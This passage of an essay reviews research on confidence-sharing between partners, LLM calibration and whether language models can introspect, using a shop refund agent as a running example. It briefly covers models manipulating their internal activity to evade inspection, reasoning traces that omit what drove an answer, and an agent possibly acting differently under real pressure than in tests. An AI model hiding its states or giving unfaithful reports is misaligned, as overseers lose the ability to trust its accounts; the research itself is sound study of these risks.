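The effect is therefore small but fairly consistent. It might show that a model connects "you" with what it has learned about itself, which would be self-locating information, or that models take "like you" as a hint that their opponents are clever. A guess of 0 also doesn't show that a model can predict its copies, because if every player were a copy and gave the same number, they would all tie whatever the number was.

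Kim acknowledges that the results come from a single game and may depend on the wording of the prompts, and doesn't claim that the models have experiences. The index can also fail to detect self-awareness in a model that has it. Kim classified GPT-4.1 nano as lacking self-awareness because it typically guessed 0 against everyone, but we can't tell from those guesses what it can represent about itself.

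Researchers could turn the agent 7 example into a better test by giving many copies of an agent the same task board, which reports that the developer wrongly thinks agent 7 has finished the refunds. They would tell some copies their number, let others work it out from the files they can edit, and give the rest no way to find out. All the copies should be able to answer questions about what the developer believes. But if mutual modelling requires self-locating information, agent 7 should reliably correct her only when it knows, or can work out, that the belief is about itself.

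## Telling a partner how sure one is

The developer and the agent have each worked out the refund the shop owes a customer, and they get different amounts. If they know nothing else, they have no reason to prefer either figure. But if she says she is half guessing and the agent says it is nearly certain, they should use the agent's figure, provided each is right about how sure to be. Telling each other how sure they are improves their decision, even though neither learns anything new about the refund.

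Judging how likely one is to be right is part of metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Confidence is the clearest example of information about one's own state that helps people act together, and psychologists have measured how much it helps.

### Two people and a faint pattern

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two displays in quick succession. Each display showed six striped patches for 85 milliseconds, and one patch in one of the displays had slightly more contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer, then learned which display was correct.

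A person's sensitivity, *s*, measures how sharply their answers improve as the difference in contrast grows. Bahrami and colleagues compared four accounts of what the partners use when they disagree. Each predicts a different sensitivity for the pair:

| What the pair uses | Pair's sensitivity | If *s* is 1 and 0.8 | If *s* is 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their choices and a coin toss | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
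| Their choices and who is usually right | the larger of *s*₁ and *s*₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How confident each is this time | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| What each saw and, separately, how reliable it is | √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

Two people of similar ability who share their confidence should do better together than either would alone. But if the weaker person's sensitivity is less than about 0.41 (√2 − 1) times the stronger person's, the pair should do worse than the stronger person alone.

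The √2 arises because the two people's errors partly cancel. Each person has a noisy impression of the difference in contrast, and their confidence is that impression divided by the standard deviation of their noise. If the true difference is *d*, the two confidences average *s*₁*d* and *s*₂*d*, and each varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The pair adds the two confidences and chooses a display by the sign of the total. The total averages (*s*₁ + *s*₂)*d*, but its standard deviation is only √2, because the two people's errors are independent.

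The same calculation explains why a weak partner does harm. Her confidence is mostly noise, but it varies as much as her partner's and gets equal weight. If the pair knew both sensitivities, they could multiply each person's confidence by that person's sensitivity before adding. That gives the formula in the last row, under which adding a second person never lowers accuracy. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, illustrate the problem with two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler overstepped the line. An umpire's confidence combines how far over the foot seemed to be with how clearly the umpire saw it, and a colleague who hears only the confidence can't separate the two.

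The results fit the confidence formula. Fifteen pairs of similar ability did better together than their better members did alone. When the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display, the advantage disappeared, and pairs with very unequal sensitivities mostly did worse than their better member alone. Partners who could see each other's choices but not discuss them did no better than the better partner alone, even though they learned the correct answer every time. Pairs still gained from working together when they could talk but never learned the correct answer. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that people might have shared what they saw separately from how reliable it was, then combined the two badly.

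### From a private signal to a shared one

Skilled typists slow down slightly after a mistake, even if they don't notice it. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, call this self-monitoring implicit and think many animals have it. It works well within an individual, where one process can adjust to signals from another without any report.

One person's brain can't access the reliability signals in another's, so people have to put those signals into a form they can share. Shea and colleagues propose that explicit metacognition serves this purpose. In their example, it lets a hunter tell his companion that he has a good fix on the rabbit, so the two can decide whose aim to rely on. Explicit metacognition starts with information about the speaker's own processing, whereas theory of mind would let the companion work out that the hunter has seen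 a rabbit.

Shea and colleagues also suggest that the ability evolved for this purpose, but call the evidence limited. Their proposed test is whether partners in an unfamiliar joint task do especially badly when they are prevented from discussing how sure they are, but not when they are prevented from discussing the task itself.

Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, argue that people learn explicit metacognition largely from one another. They divide it into three skills:

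- *Telling feelings apart.* Being afraid of a bear is different from being unsure whether one saw a bear, and mixing them up would mislead a companion.
- *Interpreting them.* People tend to believe statements that are easy to read. After experimenters exposed them to easy statements that were false and difficult ones that were true, they began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood.
- *Expressing them.* Partners need to agree whether "sure" means an 85% chance of being right or a 75% chance. People from the same culture generally agree that "certain" is stronger than "sure", but not on the exact probabilities. Groups that make decisions together quickly develop a common usage, and those that coordinate it better are more accurate.

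Heyes and colleagues have good evidence that instruction and feedback can change these skills. They acknowledge having less evidence for their stronger claim, that cultures have kept the more useful versions and dropped others, much as natural selection does with genes.

Both papers associate explicit metacognition with consciousness. Heyes and colleagues make consciousness part of their definition, while Shea and colleagues describe the representations as conscious but don't speculate about how consciousness emerged. Neither paper shows that the experience itself contributes to joint decisions. The partners need a signal that varies with the chance of being right, and that one of them can report and the other can interpret. The confidence formula would be the same if one partner were a camera that reported the strength of its signal divided by its noise. Informational access to such a signal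 is enough for joint decisions, although human brains can perhaps report these signals only when they are conscious.

### Three numbers that come apart

When the partner is a language model, "confidence" can refer to at least three numbers. The first is the probability the model assigns internally to each possible next word, including each option in a multiple-choice question. The second is the figure the model states when asked how sure it is. The third is the user's own estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

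Confidence estimates can be good or bad in two ways, which Friedemann, Bang and Yeung distinguish for people in *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of right answers. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An agent that claims 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the developer can't tell from its confidence which answers to check. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is assigned at random and 1 when discrimination is perfect.

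*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to compare models' internal probabilities with users' beliefs. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

| Discrimination | Model's internal probability | People reading its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
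| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached readers, who also overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". In the cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers to the questions didn't improve. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that the model's answer was doubtful didn't help them answer correctly because they mostly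 lacked the knowledge to find a better one.

These models are old, but more recent work shows that stated confidence and internal probability differ in newer models too. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models that did badly on ten-option questions stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above their average internal probability. In a puzzle task, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that internal probability was the worse guide. GPT-4.1 had to work out which puzzle piece a person was describing. Its internal probabilities averaged 97%, but it was right 53% of the time. It was much better calibrated when the researchers separately asked it how likely each piece was. So neither number can be assumed to be a model's real confidence.

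### How well current models judge themselves

Current models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. Two models beat the human tester. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones.

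Models' confidence estimates are less accurate on harder or more unusual tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it settled only about 10% of the problems. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by estimating 50% every time. Choosing problems with high estimates also selects the worst overestimates, so the gap might be smaller on problems someone else had picked. But a developer who assigns an agent tasks based on the agent's own estimates relies on the same kind of selection.

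*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. Differences in confidence mainly reflected which model had answered, because some models are always more confident than others. This is one narrow task, but it shows that a model can be accurate on other tasks and still give its partner no warning of its mistakes on this one.

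In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for a model's overconfidence. They had 200 people judge whether an AI was right from its confidence alone. With an overconfident AI, participants judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants never learned to use the signal well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

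The conditions were unusually good for learning, because participants got feedback immediately and the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so clearly that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of them correctly. When a model reports 98% confidence in nearly everything, the developer can learn only its average accuracy, and she may not discover for weeks that a refund was wrong.

### When good calibration isn't enough

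A hedge helps a partner only if it marks what is likely to be wrong. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded moves from their puzzle task. People who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from right ones. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. But the researchers had added the doubts themselves, knowing which moves were wrong. When they instead added doubts based on the model's own uncertainty, which flagged errors only slightly better than chance, people deferred to the doubts but didn't make better decisions.

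People may also fail to use good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. Adding explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

A calibrated signal can mislead a partner who interprets it correctly, if she knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent gives 70% confidence for each of 100 refunds, and 70 of them are right. Half the refunds involve gift cards, which the developer can see but the agent can't. The agent gets 45 of the 50 ordinary refunds right but only 25 of the 50 gift-card ones. If she checks every refund with confidence below 60%, she checks none and misses the 25 wrong gift-card refunds. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes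 a remedy, which is to calibrate the AI's confidence separately for different levels of the person's own confidence. If she told the agent she was unsure about the gift-card refunds, it could learn to report 50% for those and 90% for the rest.

Sharing confidence also stops helping when partners make the same mistakes. The √2 in the confidence formula assumes that their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the pair's sensitivity becomes

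(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √(2(1 + *ρ*))

If two partners have sensitivities of 1 and 0.8, the pair's sensitivity falls from 1.27 when their errors are independent to 1.04 when the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is 0.5. When *ρ* is above about 0.62, the pair does worse than its better member. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats the correlation between a person's and an AI's errors as one of the quantities that determine whether a team can outperform both its members.

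Confidence doesn't reveal shared mistakes, because people tend to be surest of the answers that others would also give. MindBlog's *further work on when two head are* (2012) reports that the psychologist Asher Koriat paired people's answers without letting them meet, always taking the more confident one. This alone reproduced the benefit of having two people. But on questions that most people got wrong, the more confident answer was worse than that of the better individual in the pair.

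Two copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes. If the developer asks a second copy to review the first one's refunds, and both misread the price file in the same way, she will get two confident reports of the same wrong figure. She would learn more by checking a few refunds against the bank statement.

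## What language models can report about their own states

Agents report their reasons as well as their confidence. Suppose the agent writes code that rounds a refund down by half a penny, and tells the developer it did this to follow the style guide. She would like to know whether that was the real reason. The agent might be able to find out what went on inside it when it wrote the code. Or it might have reread the code and the style guide and picked a likely reason, as she could have done herself.

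A likely reason is often the right one, but the agent may have rounded down only because most of the code it learned from does so. Nothing in the project's files would show that, and the agent might keep rounding down even if she changed the style guide.

### What counts as privileged access

A report shows privileged access only if an observer with the same public evidence couldn't match it and the report depends on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. In the shop, the public evidence is whatever the developer can read, such as the conversation, the code and the log of opened files.

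In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a less demanding definition of introspection. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and is causally linked to that state, even if someone else could have worked out the same thing. They apply this definition to two self-reports by Google's Gemini models.

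In Comșa and Shanahan's first example, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and described its creative process. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They conclude that Gemini was imitating how human writers describe their work, so the report wasn't introspective.

The second report concerned temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The network gives each possible next word a score, and the temperature *T* determines how strongly the choice favours high scores:

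*P*(word) ∝ exp(score / *T*)

If only two words are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the model picks the first 88% of the time when the temperature *T* is 0.5, and 62% of the time when *T* is 2. The network never receives the value of *T*, but it reads the text it has written so far and can infer from strange wording that the temperature is probably high. Comșa and Shanahan accept a correct answer reached this way as a minimal case of introspection, presumably without conscious experience, because the temperature affected the answer through the text.

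In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object with the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can now correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but few people would call this introspection. Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which introspection must provide information about a system's internal states more reliably than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

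They asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write a sentence about an animal or an imaginary creature and then judge their own temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. The real temperature made little difference. The other models were also shown each sentence and its prompt and asked to judge the temperature. No model judged its own temperature better than the others did, and the judgements were no better than chance. A judgement that is right only by luck would hardly meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition either.

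Song and colleagues mention the amount of computing required because an outsider with enough of it could work out a great deal from a network's internal numbers. Whether access is privileged therefore depends on the observer. The company that runs the coding agent can inspect those numbers and run the agent thousands of times, while the developer usually has only text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard that fits the developer's position. Under this standard, a model has privileged access to information if its internal states contain it and an observer who knows only the model's input and output can't reliably recover it.

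### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether they would recommend the cautious option, without first writing the answers out. They then trained other models on the first models' behaviour and had them predict the same features. The first models still predicted themselves better, although they had trouble with longer answers.

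Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this may be privileged access but suggest that the model could simply work out internally what it would answer and read the feature off the result. This resembles Robert Gordon's point that people can look at the sky to report whether they expect rain. An ability that works this way is less useful to a partner, because the developer could ask the model for its recommendation and read the answer.

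Another possible explanation is that the second model was simply a poor imitator. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with very similar ones. They asked 21 open models questions about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and checked the answers against the probabilities the models assigned internally to the sentences. If a model had privileged access, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched a similar model's. They found no sign of this. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they didn't train the models for the task, and some of the models they tested were fairly small.

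Training can also give a model a new tendency, which researchers can then ask it about. As Song, Hu and Mahowald recount, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code. The models could then describe these tendencies in statements such as "The code I write is insecure". A developer using such a model to write a shop's software could discover the problem by reading enough of the code, but asking the model could alert her before the first break-in.

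Singh and colleagues describe a more controlled version that Dillon Plunkett and colleagues ran in 2025. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose things such as flats and refrigerators for 100 imaginary people. Each person gave random weights to five features, and the training examples showed only the resulting choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models how much each feature counted. The models' reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices, where 1 is a perfect match. Training the models to report accurately raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 on kinds of purchase that this extra training didn't cover. Versions of the models without any of this training couldn't guess the weights, so common sense doesn't explain the result.

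The models had no earlier choices in context when they made these reports, so they weren't inferring the weights from their own behaviour. But an observer could estimate the weights from enough of the models' choices, as the researchers did. The models may also have retrieved facts about their preferences that were stored during training, without monitoring any decision as it happened. An agent like this could report to the developer what it generally does, but might have no special information about why it rounded this particular refund.

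### When the input gives the answer away

Some experiments seem to test a model's access to its own internal activity more directly. Li Ji-An and colleagues recorded a model's activity while it read sentences about good and bad behaviour, then sorted the sentences into two groups based on that activity. After seeing some sentences labelled with their groups, the model could label new ones quite accurately.

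Singh and colleagues show that the sentences themselves can explain this. One sentence described telling a baby "I loved her", and another described telling her "I hated her". A model can easily learn labels that follow such a difference without any access to its internal activity. When the researchers based the labels on an arbitrary pattern of activity that didn't match the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the more common label. When they used the main patterns in the activity, a simple classifier did as well as the model or better, even though it saw only the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them.

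They found a similar result in a task where models had to predict how strongly they would hold on to a fact when the prompt contradicted it, for example by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. With three categories to choose from, the models were right 42 to 54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only the two names, "France" and "Rome", were right 50 to 57% of the time. The models could therefore have succeeded without access to their own states. But this doesn't show that they used the same clues as the classifiers, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30.

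### Injected concepts

Researchers can rule out clues in the text by changing the internal state and leaving the text alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models. A network processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. To find the numbers that go with a concept such as bread, researchers compare the network's activity on a prompt about bread with its activity on a neutral one. They then add the difference, *v*, to the activity *h* at one layer:

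*h*′ = *h* + *α* × *v*

The number *α* sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the experimenters tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.

Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed an injection and named the concept. In one trial, the concept was "all caps", and the model reported an injected thought before writing anything that might have revealed the concept. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so the model could not have based this report on the prompt alone. Lindsey warns that some details, such as the model's remark that the thought seemed "overly intense", may be embellishments.

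Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. The ranges in the table cover injections at different layers and exclude trials in which the model's answer was garbled or irrelevant.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
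| Wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Neither model reported an injection when there was none. But only 30 Qwen trials and 50 Llama trials had no injection, so a false-alarm rate of several per cent could have gone unnoticed.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. If the models had some access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, but both models' most common wrong guess was "apple". Their correct guesses can be explained without such access, since injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread. In another experiment, the researchers put the injected word into the conversation beforehand, as though the model had said it. This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice an injection.

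Injection also makes models answer yes to questions whose correct answer is no. At one setting, Qwen answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported injections into another model as often as injections into itself. Lederman and Mahowald still think there is a real effect, because at some layers Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it gave any of these false answers.

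Singh and colleagues ask whether the models detect changes to their internal activity specifically or just anything unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt itself pushed the model towards a concept with lines like "All that matters is apple". When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought in 10.9% of trials with an injection and 48.5% of trials with only the leading prompt.

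They then allowed models to answer that somebody had manipulated the prompt. The table shows how Llama-3.1-70B answered with one wording of the question.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added pushy text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama reported an injected thought more than twice as often after an injection as after pushy text, so its reports contained some information about what had happened. But when it reported noticing something on an injection trial, it attributed this to the prompt nearly as often as to an injected thought. With the researchers' main wording, it did no better than chance.

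This undermines the claim that the models recognise injections as such. The models may still have some access to their own states because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a system could monitor a state without identifying its source. A person can notice feeling tense without knowing whether the cause is coffee or a deadline. An agent's report that "something about this task is throwing me off" would be useful to the developer even if it didn't identify the cause, as long as false alarms were rare.

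Singh and colleagues also argue that a perfect score wouldn't establish introspection in the strong sense they mean. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a layer got too large. This rule would have privileged access, but they doubt that it would monitor anything. They want evidence that some part of the network represents its other states as states, and that other parts use this information, for example to hedge an answer. This requirement makes sense for a theory of introspection, but a partner who needs to know that something has gone wrong could rely on the simple rule.

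### What the network contains and what it reports

The network's internal activity sometimes contains a signal that the model doesn't report. In trials where a model denied noticing an injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the later layers suppressed the difference. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge care about what researchers conclude from finding information in a network. Finding this signal shows that a model's "no" isn't good evidence that the network registered nothing, but it doesn't show that the model knew the answer and hid it.

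Other researchers study how such reports arise. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, examine how models detect injected concepts. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models trained to report simple internal signals. In these models, the parts of the network that report injected signals also help report signals that arise on their own, though the overlap is only moderate. If that holds more widely, we may be able to learn something about reports in ordinary use from injection experiments. The paper leaves open whether models have privileged access to their own states without such training.

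Researchers have also trained models to describe their internal activity in words. According to Singh and colleagues, models in these studies explain their own activity better than other models can. They attribute this to the way networks are built, because a network already works with its own internal code, while another network would first have to learn to translate it. A company that wanted an agent's activity explained would therefore have a practical reason to use the agent itself.

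If a model could deliberately change its internal states, reports based on them would be less trustworthy. Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can do this by having four open models write the same sentence 50 times. After each repetition, the model received a score based on its internal activity, for example on how positively it represented the sentence. Its task was to raise the score without being told what it measured. Some sessions rewarded activity in one direction, some in the opposite direction, and some gave random scores.

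The direction of the reward made a statistically significant difference in 45 of 120 comparisons, but the effects were small and varied between models. Aoki and colleagues suggest that current models may be less able to hide what is going on inside them than people had feared. They tested models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and note that more capable ones might be better at hiding it.

### Reasoning traces

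The developer may not need to ask the agent why it rounded the refund down, because many models write a reasoning trace before they act. A trace has an advantage over an explanation written afterwards because it can affect the decision. The model's next words depend on everything before them, so a line like "the guide asks for rounding down" can influence the code that follows. Comșa and Shanahan make a similar point about Gemini's claim to have adjusted the wording of the elephant poem. The claim might make sense for a model that works through drafts in a trace, but the version they used didn't do this.

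A trace can also leave out factors that influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models were then more likely to choose A on new questions, and they wrote reasoning that justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Each word of a trace comes from a large computation, most of which the model never writes down. Training a model to reach right answers doesn't by itself reward it for listing everything that influenced them.

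Conversely, a trace can contain a correct line that the model doesn't act on, as in some of the word games that Rocca and colleagues' models lost.

A developer can check whether a particular line affected the agent's decision by changing it. Suppose the developer deletes the line about the style guide and has the agent continue from the edited trace. If the agent still rounds down, the line probably wasn't needed for the decision. If it no longer rounds down, the line mattered, though other influences may have mattered too.

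Once a trace exists, anyone who can read it has the same evidence as the agent, so it gives the agent no privileged access to its own states. A trace may still be harder for the agent to fake than a final answer. Aoki and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen Yueh-Han and others, which found that reasoning models have less control over their traces than over their final answers. A trace is therefore useful evidence of what the agent considered, but the developer shouldn't assume it is complete.

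### When a partner needs privileged access

Most of what the developer needs to know about the agent is already recorded, for example in the log of opened files or the test results. If the agent tells her "I haven't seen your change to the pricing file", it makes no difference to her whether it looked this up or has special access to its own state. The report has to be accurate and reach her before she writes code that relies on the agent knowing about the change. An outside source may even be better than the agent's own report, since the classifiers that Singh and colleagues trained matched or beat the models at predicting the models' own states.

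Privileged access matters when there is no adequate outside evidence. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, list three such situations, which could all come up in the shop:

- *The output is too long or complicated for a person to understand.* The agent rewrites the whole payment system overnight, and the developer asks which part it had most trouble with.
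- *The behaviour is too rare to observe.* She asks whether it would ever approve a refund without a manager if the manager couldn't be reached and the customer was desperate.
- *The claim is about purely internal reasoning.* "Do refunds the same way" has two readings that lead to the same code today but will differ when the shop holds its first sale, and she asks which one the agent had in mind.

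She can sometimes get around the problem. In the last case, she could ask the agent to write the code for a sale and see what it does, but only if she has thought of the sale. In the second, she could stage a test, though the agent might behave differently when the pressure is real.

In these situations, she also finds it hardest to check whether a report is true. An agent may have described its ordinary refunds accurately because it read them off the code, which would not help with a case that has never happened. To trust its reports about such a case, she would need a reason to think they come from the same process as its decisions.

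Atkinson and colleagues looked for such a reason inside the network. Using Plunkett's method, they trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Early in training, its choices already followed the characters' preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Later in training, the two correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report anything.

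They then built 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. For each model, they measured how much each part of the newly trained components contributed to choosing and to reporting, and calculated the similarity between the two patterns. A value of 1 would mean that the patterns had the same shape. The similarity, which the researchers could calculate without reading the models' reports, averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

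The setting was small and artificial. The preferences belonged to invented characters, the researchers knew the right answers, and they selected pairs with a large difference in accuracy. Nobody has shown that the method works on an agent's account of why it rounded a refund. If it did, the company that supplies the agent could run the check and tell the developer which of the agent's explanations to take seriously. The developer couldn't run it herself because it requires access to the agent's neural network.
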